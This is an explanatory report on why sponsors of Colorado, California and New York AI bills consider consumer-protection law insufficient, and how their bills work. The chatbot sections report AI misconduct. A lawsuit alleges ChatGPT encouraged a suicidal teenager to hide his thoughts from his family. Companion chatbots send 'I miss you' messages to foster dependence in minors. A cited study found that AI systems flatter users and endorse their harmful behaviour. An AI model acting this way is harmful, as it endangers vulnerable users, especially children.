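# Why sponsors of state AI bills say consumer-protection law is not enough

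## What consumer-protection law covers and what the four sponsors proposed

Every US state has a general statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, usually called a consumer-protection act. The state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can investigate and sue companies under it. Legislatures passed most of these statutes in the 1960s and 1970s, but their wording is broad, and several attorneys general have said they already apply to companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence.

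Four state legislators wrote new statutes aimed at AI between 2024 and 2026: Robert Rodriguez in Colorado, Steve Padilla and Scott Wiener in California, and Alex Bores in New York. Critics of such laws say they add new rules where existing ones are already enough. Who is right depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what conduct consumer-protection law prohibits, what an attorney general has to show, and who else can sue.

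### How a consumer-protection act works

Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it would probably mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses to do. Under this federal test, the company need not have intended to mislead anyone. Many states follow the FTC, but some require more. Colorado's general ban on unfair or deceptive acts, for example, applies only to businesses that act knowingly or recklessly.

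An unfair practice need not involve any falsehood. Under the federal test, which Congress wrote into the FTC's governing statute in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets all of these conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

A landlord might turn applicants away because of an unreliable screening score. Losing the apartment is arguably a substantial injury, and an applicant who never learns that the score exists can hardly avoid that injury. The landlord would answer that screening prevents unpaid rent and so keeps rents down for everyone else. To win, the enforcer would have to show that the harm outweighs that benefit. This requires evidence of how often the score is wrong, which the landlord or the software company usually holds.

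The words "likely to" let an enforcer act before anyone is hurt, so consumer-protection law is not limited to harm that has already happened. But the FTC wrote in 1980 that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which matters a good deal for chatbots.

State consumer-protection laws differ from the federal model in ways that affect all four sponsors. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of these is enough for a violation. "Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public. California courts have never settled on a single test for "unfair" in consumer cases. Under the "unlawful" branch, a company that breaks almost any other law in the course of business also violates the Unfair Competition Law, and the attorney general can seek that law's remedies. This branch therefore covers only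 breaches of duties that other statutes impose. If no statute requires a chatbot company to do anything about suicidal users, its failure to act is not a violation under this branch, but once the legislature creates such a duty, breaching it automatically violates the Unfair Competition Law as well.

New York's general consumer-protection statute covered only deceptive practices until 2026, when an amendment allowed the attorney general to also sue over unfair and abusive ones. So the unfairness argument was not available under that statute when Bores first introduced his bill.

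Connecticut's consumer-protection act gives its attorney general fairly typical powers. According to Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026), the state's enforcers can demand documents and records, compel testimony and enter business premises. If they win in court, they can obtain an injunction (an order to stop or change the practice), restitution (money returned to the people who lost it) and civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. The maximum penalty per violation is $2,500 in California and $20,000 in Colorado. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the same $20,000 maximum for Colorado's new AI law. Each penalty is small compared with a large technology company's revenue, but the total rises quickly if a court counts each affected consumer as a separate violation.

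Many consumer-protection acts give individuals a private right of action, which lets them sue without waiting for the state, but the injury usually has to be financial. Connecticut requires a measurable loss of money or property, as Privacy World notes. California voters added a similar requirement to the state's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, and private plaintiffs who meet it can win only an injunction and restitution, not damages. A person with a grave non-financial injury has to sue under other law, usually negligence.

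### The case that existing law is enough

The best evidence for this view comes from the enforcers. In January 2025 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, issued a legal advisory that applied the state's Unfair Competition Law, civil-rights laws and privacy laws to AI. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office had already issued an advisory in April 2024. *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* states that the novelty, complexity and "claimed inscrutability" of AI systems do not put them beyond the state's consumer-protection act.

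The Massachusetts examples go well beyond false advertising. The office considers it unfair or deceptive to claim without testing that a system is free from bias, to supply a system that does not work for its advertised purpose, or to sell one that performs in the laboratory but fails in the real world. Discrimination by algorithm also counts because, under a state regulation much like California's borrowing rule, breaking a law that protects public health, safety or welfare violates the consumer-protection act.

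The advisory cites *American Shooting Sports Council v. Attorney General* (1999), in which the state's highest court upheld handgun-safety regulations that the attorney general had issued under the consumer-protection act. The court reasoned that selling a product with hidden dangers can be unfair when the average user cannot detect them and a warning would not cure them. Much the same could be said of many AI systems. If the precedent carries over, an attorney general with rule-making power could, without a new statute, impose duties on AI companies to test or disclose before anyone has been harmed. Not every attorney general has that power, however, and a rule for AI would surely draw a lawsuit.

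The argument from these materials is roughly that legislators cannot predict what AI products will look like in five years, so a statute that defines its terms by today's technology may not cover later products. On this argument, a standard such as "unfair" does not have that problem. Massachusetts courts have described theirs as meant "to grow and change with the times."

Broad standards also spare companies a new set of forms to fill in. Chris Davis of CBIA, a Connecticut business association, made this point in CBIA's *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026), saying that existing law already gives meaningful protection and that overlapping AI rules weigh most on small employers without legal staff. (Strictly, the old standards are not free to comply with. A careful company will still pay for testing. But it has paid, or should have paid, for that already.)

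Existing consumer-protection laws are already in force. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) wrote that state regulators "need not wait for bespoke legislation to act." Colorado's history gives this some support. The state enacted a broad AI law in 2024, argued over it for two years and replaced it before it took effect. Throughout that time, Colorado's consumer-protection act applied to AI companies as it did to everyone else.

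The guidance does not settle whether existing law is enough. An advisory is an attorney general's reading of the law and does not bind courts, as CBIA acknowledges of Connecticut's. The guidance also addresses whether existing law applies to AI, not whether that law is sufficient, and neither the Massachusetts nor the Connecticut office said that new statutes were unnecessary. In a February 2026 memorandum, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong praised his existing tools but also referred to "additional protections for families through legislative action," as quoted in the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Massachusetts advisory concedes that companies often hide their use of AI from consumers, who lack the skill and opportunity to test it.

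### The sponsors and their bills

Robert Rodriguez was a prime sponsor of both Colorado acts. He was majority leader of the state Senate in May 2026, when CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported the signing of the second. Steve Padilla, a state senator from San Diego, wrote California's first law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. His office's *A Victory for Children* credits the second, SB 1119, to him and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator from San Francisco. Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as a member of the State Assembly from Manhattan.

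In the table, a developer is a company that builds an AI system and a deployer is a business or agency that uses it on people. Frontier developers train the most capable and expensive models. The California bills identify those models partly by a training threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations.

| Bill | Who is covered | Main duty | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
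| SB 24-205 (Colorado, Rodriguez) | Developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination; assess impacts every year | Attorney general | Never took effect; SB 26-189 replaced it |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado, Rodriguez) | Developers and deployers of technology that materially influences decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits | Tell people about the technology; explain adverse outcomes within 30 days; offer data correction and human review | Attorney general only | Signed May 14, 2026; start date January 1, 2027 |
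| SB 243 (California, Padilla) | Operators of companion chatbots | Keep a protocol for suicidal users; disclose that the chatbot is AI; remind minors to take breaks | Injured individuals, through private suits | In force since January 1, 2026; SB 1119 removes its separate duties toward known minors |
| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (California, Padilla and others) | Operators of companion chatbots, with most duties falling on those that admit under-18s | Assess and reduce risks to children before release; undergo independent audits | Public prosecutors; injured children and their parents | Signed September 10, 2026; main duties start July 1, 2027 |
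| SB 1047 (California, Wiener) | Developers of models above the threshold that cost over $100 million to train | Adopt a safety plan and a shutdown capability; take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Attorney general | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California, Wiener) | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | Attorney general | In force since January 1, 2026 |
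| RAISE Act (New York, Bores) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new state oversight office | Signed December 2025; start date January 1, 2027 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay Colorado's start date. The replacement law is also much lighter than the original. It keeps duties of notice, explanation and record-keeping but drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff explains.

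The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) extends the state's existing consumer-protection act. It makes any violation of the new law a deceptive trade practice by adding such violations to the older act's list, as item "(uuuu)". The attorney general now has to prove only that a required notice was missing, not that its absence would have misled anyone.

Enforcement has limits, though. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a curable problem before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Private individuals and companies cannot sue under the act. The legislature appropriated $46,190 to carry it out in the first year, on the assumption that the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

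California's chatbot laws rely more on lawsuits by injured people. SB 243 creates a limited private right of action for users who can show injury from a violation, as TechInformed's *California passes SB 243, first child safety rules for AI chatbots* reports, and the injury need not be financial. The law gives the attorney general no express role, but the attorney general can probably enforce it through the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law. For children, SB 1119 gives public prosecutors explicit authority, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It also lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue.

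The two frontier laws enacted so far are very similar. New York's law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and notify the state of incidents of critical harm. The new oversight office is within the state's financial regulator, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026).

The sponsors seldom discuss consumer-protection acts by name. *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill by California Assembly Judiciary Committee staff, gives the Unfair Competition Law one line in a list of existing statutes. In a statement in the same document, Padilla says that "our laws are falling behind" but does not mention that law. Committee staff and supporters did much of the detailed legal comparison, and the sponsors' own claims are simpler.

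Rodriguez argues that people cannot contest a decision when they do not know that software helped make it. Padilla is concerned that a chatbot can seriously harm a child without deceiving anyone. Wiener and Bores argue that some AI disasters would be too large for any later lawsuit to compensate, so the law has to require precautions.

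## Robert Rodriguez on automated decisions that people cannot see

Robert Rodriguez has mostly argued for AI legislation by comparing AI to other products. Days after Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, Rodriguez told an online audience that when someone builds a product "there needs to be some accountability and responsibility with it," according to Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026*. He also called the act a floor for other states to build on, and said states had to protect their residents without waiting for Congress. In an August 2025 floor speech quoted in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*, he asked whether a company whose system decides who gets hired, what tenants pay and who receives medical care should "ever be held to account."

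Colorado's consumer-protection and anti-discrimination acts already make companies accountable, at least on paper. The argument that these laws are not enough depends on the decisions being hidden. Rodriguez mostly leaves this point out of his published remarks, although both of his acts require notice.

In ACLU of Colorado and others' *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, labor and consumer groups that supported Rodriguez wrote that "people often don't know which companies are using automated decision systems." They thought companies had good reasons to keep it that way, because customers and workers dislike automated decisions, secrecy keeps regulators away, and outsiders don't find out if a tool doesn't work. Representative Manny Rutinel, another prime sponsor, warned of "hidden and powerful algorithms" in Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence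 Consumer Protection Law* (2024).

Brianna Titone, a prime sponsor in the House, was more concerned with who should be responsible for the software. Developers are "the ones that really have the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does," she told Wilson, in *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected*. A landlord who buys a screening tool usually cannot see how it works or test it on more than a few hundred tenants, while the developer can do both. But discrimination law applies mainly to whoever makes the decision, so the developer may have less legal reason than the landlord to look for faults.

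### What the 2024 act required

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. It set out these duties, in roughly the order in which a company would meet them:

1. Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or impact that results from the use of an automated system. This duty fell on both developers and deployers.
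2. Assess the impact of each system. The deployer had to document the system's purpose, data and performance, test it for discrimination risks, and plan how to monitor it in use.
3. Tell people before the decision that the system was in use, what it was for and what part it played.
4. Explain the principal reasons for an adverse decision.
5. Let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where that was technically feasible.

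Under the 2024 act, as under the law that replaced it, a breach counted as a deceptive trade practice that only the attorney general could pursue. The 2024 act therefore set out duties to be enforced through the older consumer-protection act. Rodriguez was in effect complaining that the older act gave the attorney general too few specific duties to enforce against companies that use AI.

Some supporters of SB 24-205 thought existing law was stronger in places. ACLU of Colorado and others pointed out that discrimination law prohibits discrimination whether or not the company took care to avoid it. They argued that imposing only a duty of care signals that software gets a laxer standard. They also objected that SB 24-205 gave consumers no right to sue, although consumers can sue over other breaches of the consumer-protection act. These are fair criticisms, but SB 24-205 left existing discrimination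 claims in place, and its duties applied before anyone had complained.

### A rejected rental applicant

Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment in Denver. The landlord's software gives her a risk score of 82 out of 100, mainly because it wrongly matched her to another person's eviction record, and the landlord rejects anyone who scores above 75.

Under the consumer-protection and anti-discrimination acts alone, the landlord can send her a one-line refusal that does not mention the software. If she finds out about it, the facts do not fit a claim well. Colorado's consumer-protection act treats withholding information as deceptive mainly when a business does it to induce a consumer into a transaction, and this landlord turned her away. The attorney general could call the practice unfair, but would have to show that the landlord acted knowingly or recklessly.

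Discrimination law does not cover a simple mix-up of names, because the applicant would have to connect the refusal to a protected characteristic such as race or disability. If the software scores Black applicants worse, the evidence is in the scores of hundreds of other applicants, which she does not have. A court could order the landlord to produce those scores, but only after she had learned enough to bring a plausible case.

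Federal law already fills part of this gap. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects someone because of a screening company's report must name the company, and the applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. In many cases, that would expose the mistaken eviction without a new Colorado statute. Lenders must also give specific reasons for refusing credit. These federal rules generally do not help when a landlord runs its own software on its own records. Still, Rodriguez's argument is probably weaker for tenant screening and lending than for software that ranks job applications.

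If SB 24-205 had taken effect, she would have known about the software before the decision. Afterwards she would have received the main reasons for it, presumably including the eviction, and could have corrected the record and appealed. The attorney general could also have demanded the landlord's impact assessment and checked it for a racial pattern, although many landlords would not have needed one because the act exempted most businesses with fewer than 50 employees. She could not have sued over a breach of the act, but she could have used the explanation as evidence in a discrimination case.

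Under Colorado's SB 26-189, a prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough to tell her in advance that software will influence the decision. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the landlord must describe in plain language what part the software played and explain how she can find out who developed it and what kinds of data it used. She can have the eviction record corrected, but the right of correction excludes predictions and scores, so her score of 82 stands unless someone reconsiders her application.

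She can also ask for a review by someone who has the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the software's output. But the landlord owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," and a landlord with three hundred applicants for one building may say that a review is not commercially reasonable.

The new act does not expressly entitle her to the principal reasons or to her score, but the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would not let a deployer satisfy the duty by citing "internal standards or policies." In one example, a tenant has to pay a larger deposit because software predicted property damage. The landlord must disclose the score, also 82 out of 100, and the rental history and credit score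 behind it. The department has since revised the draft, so the final requirement may differ.

If that part of the draft stays in, SB 26-189 would deal with the mistaken eviction nearly as well as the 2024 act. It would do much worse with a racial pattern in rejections, because it doesn't require anyone to test the software for one, and an explanation of a single rejection will not reveal it.

### The August 2025 special session

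Opponents of SB 24-205 proposed confirming that existing law covers AI and adding little or nothing to it. They got a chance to pursue this in August 2025, when Polis called legislators back to close a $1.2 billion budget gap and also asked them to reconsider the AI act.

HB25B-1008 was the stronger version of this proposal. Its sponsors were Representatives William Lindstedt and Michael Carter and Senators Judy Amabile and Lisa Frizell, three Democrats and a Republican. According to the summary in Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2025), the attorney general could sue developers and deployers whose use of AI violated the consumer-protection act. Individuals could also bring discrimination complaints against developers before the state's civil rights division. This partly addressed Titone's concern about developers.

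The bill also required companies to disclose, in some circumstances, that a consumer was interacting with AI. That would probably not have helped the rental applicant, who fills in a form, hears back from a landlord, and never interacts with the scoring software in the ordinary sense. The House gave the bill preliminary approval on August 24 but put off the final vote the next day, and the bill went no further.

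Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, proposed repealing the 2024 act in SB25B-008. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Clarifying Anti-Discrimination Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the text of the bill, would have applied every state ban on discrimination regardless of the technology used. Developers would have been liable only if they intentionally took part in discrimination, directed it or knowingly aided it. This approach has some merit, because a landlord who discriminates with a spreadsheet does the same harm as one who uses machine learning. But the bill expressly left the burden of proof unchanged and required no disclosure, so applicants would have been no better able to discover or prove discrimination. A Senate committee killed it by 3 votes to 2, about ten minutes after Baisley began presenting it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's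 *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025).

Rodriguez's own bill, SB25B-004, would have replaced the 2024 act with a narrower set of disclosure duties. By the Sunday of the session, he had dropped a requirement to tell rejected people which twenty personal characteristics most influenced the decision, and had offered to delay the 2024 act by three months. Leading Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal.

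It collapsed over joint and several liability, a rule that lets an injured person collect the whole award from any responsible party. Suppose a court awards a rejected tenant $100,000 and finds the landlord 70 percent at fault and the software company 30 percent. The tenant can collect all $100,000 from the software company, which must then try to recover $70,000 from the landlord. This helps a tenant who cannot tell whether the fault lay in the software or in how the landlord set it up. For a developer with thousands of customers, it means paying for mistakes it did not make and perhaps could not have prevented.

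The bill originally protected developers in some circumstances, such as when a deployer misused the system. Rodriguez removed those protections during the Senate debate, and the technology companies then refused to accept the bill. He withdrew the liability provision on Monday, but it was too late. "Big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability," he said. Titone complained that the companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make." Simon, who openly favors the 2024 act, reports both remarks. Rodriguez then cut his bill down to one change, moving the start of SB 24-205 from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

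Woodruff (2026) reported in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* that Rodriguez later blamed the "massive amounts of money" technology companies spent on lobbying. More than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to work on his special-session bill. The lobbying surely mattered, but school districts had also found the 2024 act too burdensome, and its own sponsors had signed a letter with the governor and attorney general in June 2024 calling for changes.

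### The replacement and the lawsuit

The bill that Polis signed on May 14, 2026 came largely from a working group he had appointed. Rodriguez sponsored it without much enthusiasm. "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that," he told a Senate committee, and described it as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements." He told the committee that the bill responded to the Trump administration's different direction on AI regulation. But in an interview around the same time, he said he had not structured it to meet federal concerns, according to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026).

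SB 26-189 reflects Rodriguez's basic point about hidden decisions. A company now has to disclose scoring that consumers do not see, which HB25B-1008 as introduced probably did not require. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce supported the new bill, and even Baisley co-sponsored it.

On discrimination itself, the new act is closer to what the other side wanted. Developers and deployers are each liable under existing anti-discrimination law for their share of the fault, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. In the example above, the software company would generally owe $30,000. SB 26-189 also voids contract clauses that would make the landlord cover the company's share.

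Rodriguez said he expected the remaining liability to push developers to check their products before selling them. If it does, the pressure will come mostly from existing discrimination law, roughly as his opponents had argued. The new disclosures may still make that law easier to use, because rejected applicants will know there is a software company they could sue.

For now, nobody can enforce the new duties. xAI sued over SB 24-205 in April 2026, before the legislature replaced it. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the act's discrimination provisions would force developers to alter their models' outputs to match the state's preferred views. Its claims rested on free speech, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side,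 the first time the federal government had challenged a state AI law in court.

Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed in a joint motion to suspend enforcement of SB 24-205, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung made the agreement binding on April 27. News reports differ on whether Weiser or the court suspended enforcement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) barred Weiser from enforcing SB 24-205 or any replacement enacted that session, and from opening an investigation. The bar covers all violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request. If the rules became final on December 31, xAI could wait until January 28, 2027.

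SB 26-189 can therefore take effect on January 1 as planned, but the attorney general, its only enforcer, will not be able to act on early violations even if Colorado later wins. (The Sum & Substance wrongly reported that enforcement falls under the state's anti-discrimination act.) xAI may also have to change its case, because the legislature has removed the duty to prevent discrimination that was its main complaint. It might now have to argue that the required disclosures are unconstitutional.

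Weiser has to adopt the rules by January 1. His office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. For that hearing, Crenshaw (2026) submitted *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter asking on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," but Crenshaw objected that the promise was not binding. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

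Crenshaw also wanted the department to narrow a presumption about when software "materially influences" a decision. The presumption matters because SB 26-189 applies only to software that has such an influence, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. ACLU of Colorado and others had warned about this problem under the 2024 act. They cited New York City's ordinance on hiring software, which covers only tools that dominate or effectively replace human judgment. Companies had almost entirely ignored it. An employer could say that a score was one factor among many and disclose nothing, and a rejected applicant who did not know about the score could hardly dispute it.

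## Steve Padilla on chatbots that harm without deceiving

Padilla's case for regulating companion chatbots is mainly about incentives. Shortly before SB 243 passed in September 2025, he told the Senate that technology companies, if left alone, have an incentive to keep young users' attention even when those users' relationships with other people suffer, according to his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. A company can do this without making a false statement, so a law against deception would do little to prevent it.

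Padilla built the case around two deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework. According to his parents' lawsuit, he later told it about his suicidal thoughts, and it encouraged him to keep them from his family.

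On August 27, 2025, the day after the Raines sued, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. In the letter (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025), he cited OpenAI's admission that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. He responded that the company wanted to encourage long exchanges. He concluded that "Big Tech is not capable of policing itself" and that families needed a right to sue "noncompliant and negligent developers."

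The point about long conversations is a good one, because it means the product gets less safe the more a child uses it. But it only shows that someone other than the company should police it, and Padilla never really explains why the attorney general could not do so under existing law. When the legislature passed SB 1119 in August 2026, he said California was "filling the regulatory void," according to his office. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) made a narrower claim, that before 2025 no California law specifically targeted the risks of companion chatbots. General laws still applied to them. On the day SB 243 passed, the FTC announced an inquiry into seven companies over their chatbots' effects on children.

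### The 2018 bot law

The most direct legal argument over SB 243 was about SB 1001, a law California passed in 2018. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies said this law already protected people against deceptive bots. SB 1001 makes it illegal to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive the person in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

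Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) answered that the main concern was "the emotional entanglement that can lead to real-world harm," not deception. The staff gave Padilla's bill a clearer legal rationale than he did.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to a chatbot for three hours every night. She knows it is a machine. When she logs off, the chatbot sends her messages saying it misses her, and over several months she stops seeing her friends. SB 1001 does not apply, because nobody has misled her about what the chatbot is or tried to sell her anything.

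An attorney general could call the company's conduct unfair, but the user's injury so far is emotional, and the company would point to the benefits for other users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study in which 3 percent of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. A court would have to weigh that benefit against the harm to this user.

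There is some evidence that people become attached to chatbots they know to be artificial. Fraser and colleagues, whom the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes, report that users often understand that they are not talking to a person and still find the relationship meaningful. The committee also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to keep using them, so a company has little commercial reason to fix the problem. (That study was about ordinary conflicts between people. It is only indirect evidence about suicidal teenagers.)

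Committee staff disagreed about how much deception matters. A week after the privacy committee's analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Judiciary (2025) wrote that many users "cannot easily distinguish between chatbot and human." If so, a disclosure rule would help those users, but it would not help the girl in the example.

### SB 243 as enacted

SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to do the following:

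- Tell users that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.
- Keep and publish a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
- Tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
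- Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- Report each year, starting in July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made.

Someone injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees.

The bill was originally stronger. The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) in April 2025 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, roughly how slot machines keep people playing, or from encouraging more use. Assembly committee staff cited unsolicited "I miss you" messages as an example. Every user would have received the reminders, and outside auditors would have checked compliance. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), Assembly amendments "significantly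 narrow the requirements" and eliminate the audits.

These amendments removed most of the provisions on emotional dependence, including all the limits on rewards and encouragement. The general duty to disclose now applies only where a reasonable person would be misled, which is close to the ordinary test for a deceptive practice. Staff had defended the bill by arguing that deception was not the main problem, but the legislature passed a version whose main disclosure rule depends on it. The girl in the example gets a reminder every three hours if the operator knows her age, and the messages can continue. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had supported the bill in July, but neither was on the list of supporters at the final vote.

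Padilla kept general-purpose chatbots in the bill. TechNet argued in July 2025 that they "simply don't present the same risk of deception or harm" as realistic characters. By then Adam Raine had died after months of talking to ChatGPT, though the public did not yet know. In an August letter, Padilla used Raine's case to argue against exempting general-purpose chatbots, and the enacted definition does not exempt them.

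### A second law within a year

On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other dangerous conduct. Newsom wrote that the restriction might amount to a total ban, and promised to work on a new bill the following year to build on SB 243.

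The legislature's return to the subject is little evidence of how well SB 243 worked, because Newsom had promised another bill before SB 243 took effect. TechNet was right when it objected in 2026 that there was "no empirical record" for judging the first law, since the first annual reports were more than a year away. The second law does show how much the legislature had left out of the first.

Under the final text of SB 1119, as published by GovBuddy, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) note that many other states' chatbot laws protect minors only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. They add that proposed California rules, which will set the standard where a device's age signal is unavailable, would not let a company rely solely on the age a user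 gives.

Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reduce any they find. The harms they must consider include severe emotional harm that is reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child." This goes further than the FTC's policy, under which emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

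The girl in the example would notice the difference. Unless a parent changes the settings, the operator has to turn off push notifications, limit her to one hour per session and two hours a day, and stop the chatbot from carrying earlier conversations into new ones (with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over). It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from:

- expressing romantic interest in her;
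- claiming to understand her because of a special relationship;
- encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support;
- flattering her excessively;
- discouraging her from taking breaks or from telling an adult about a safety concern.

None of these rules depends on whether anyone deceived her. SB 1119 fits Padilla's argument about attention much better than SB 243 does.

If the operator determines that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years. These records could matter a good deal in a later lawsuit, because the company holds the evidence.

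Her right to sue is narrower than the bill's list of duties. She can recover only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress." Losing touch with her friends would probably not qualify by itself. SB 1119 has no minimum award like the $1,000 in SB 243, and private plaintiffs cannot base a claim under the Unfair Competition Law on a breach of SB 1119. Public prosecutors do not have to show such distress and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

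SB 1119 also has weaknesses in timing and coverage. The first independent audits of existing chatbots are not due until January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including Character.AI, are exempt from them until 2032. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's duties toward known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements start on July 1. For those six months, neither act seems to require break reminders for children or specific measures against sexually explicit material, although the self-harm protocol still applies.

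### Free speech and private lawsuits

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, opposed SB 243 on First Amendment grounds. It argued that the limits on rewards and encouragement restricted speech to all users, including adults, and that the self-harm protocol regulated speech by its content. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such rules, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. EFF accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling interest, but thought the word "protocol" was too vague for companies to know how to comply. It also objected to the warning about minors because the warning implies that every companion chatbot is a risk to them.

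The Assembly Judiciary staff took some of EFF's objections seriously. They thought a factual notice that a chatbot is AI would probably survive a court challenge, since courts are more lenient about requiring uncontroversial facts. They were less sure about a duty to report how often users or chatbots raised suicide. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked a California law that made social-media companies report on how they handled hate speech and similar content. The enacted version instead requires companies to report the number of crisis referrals. The legislature also dropped the limits on rewards, as EFF had wanted, but kept the protocol and the warning.

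SB 1119 is more exposed to a legal challenge because it restricts what a chatbot may express to a child. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee argued in July 2026 that AI-generated text is not necessarily anyone's protected speech, and that the bill generally covered content an adult would probably be liable for saying to a child. The second claim is plausible for encouraging suicide, but not for excessive praise or for telling a lonely child that she can always come to you for support, which adults lawfully do all the time. The state would have to defend those rules by arguing that chatbots are different from people.

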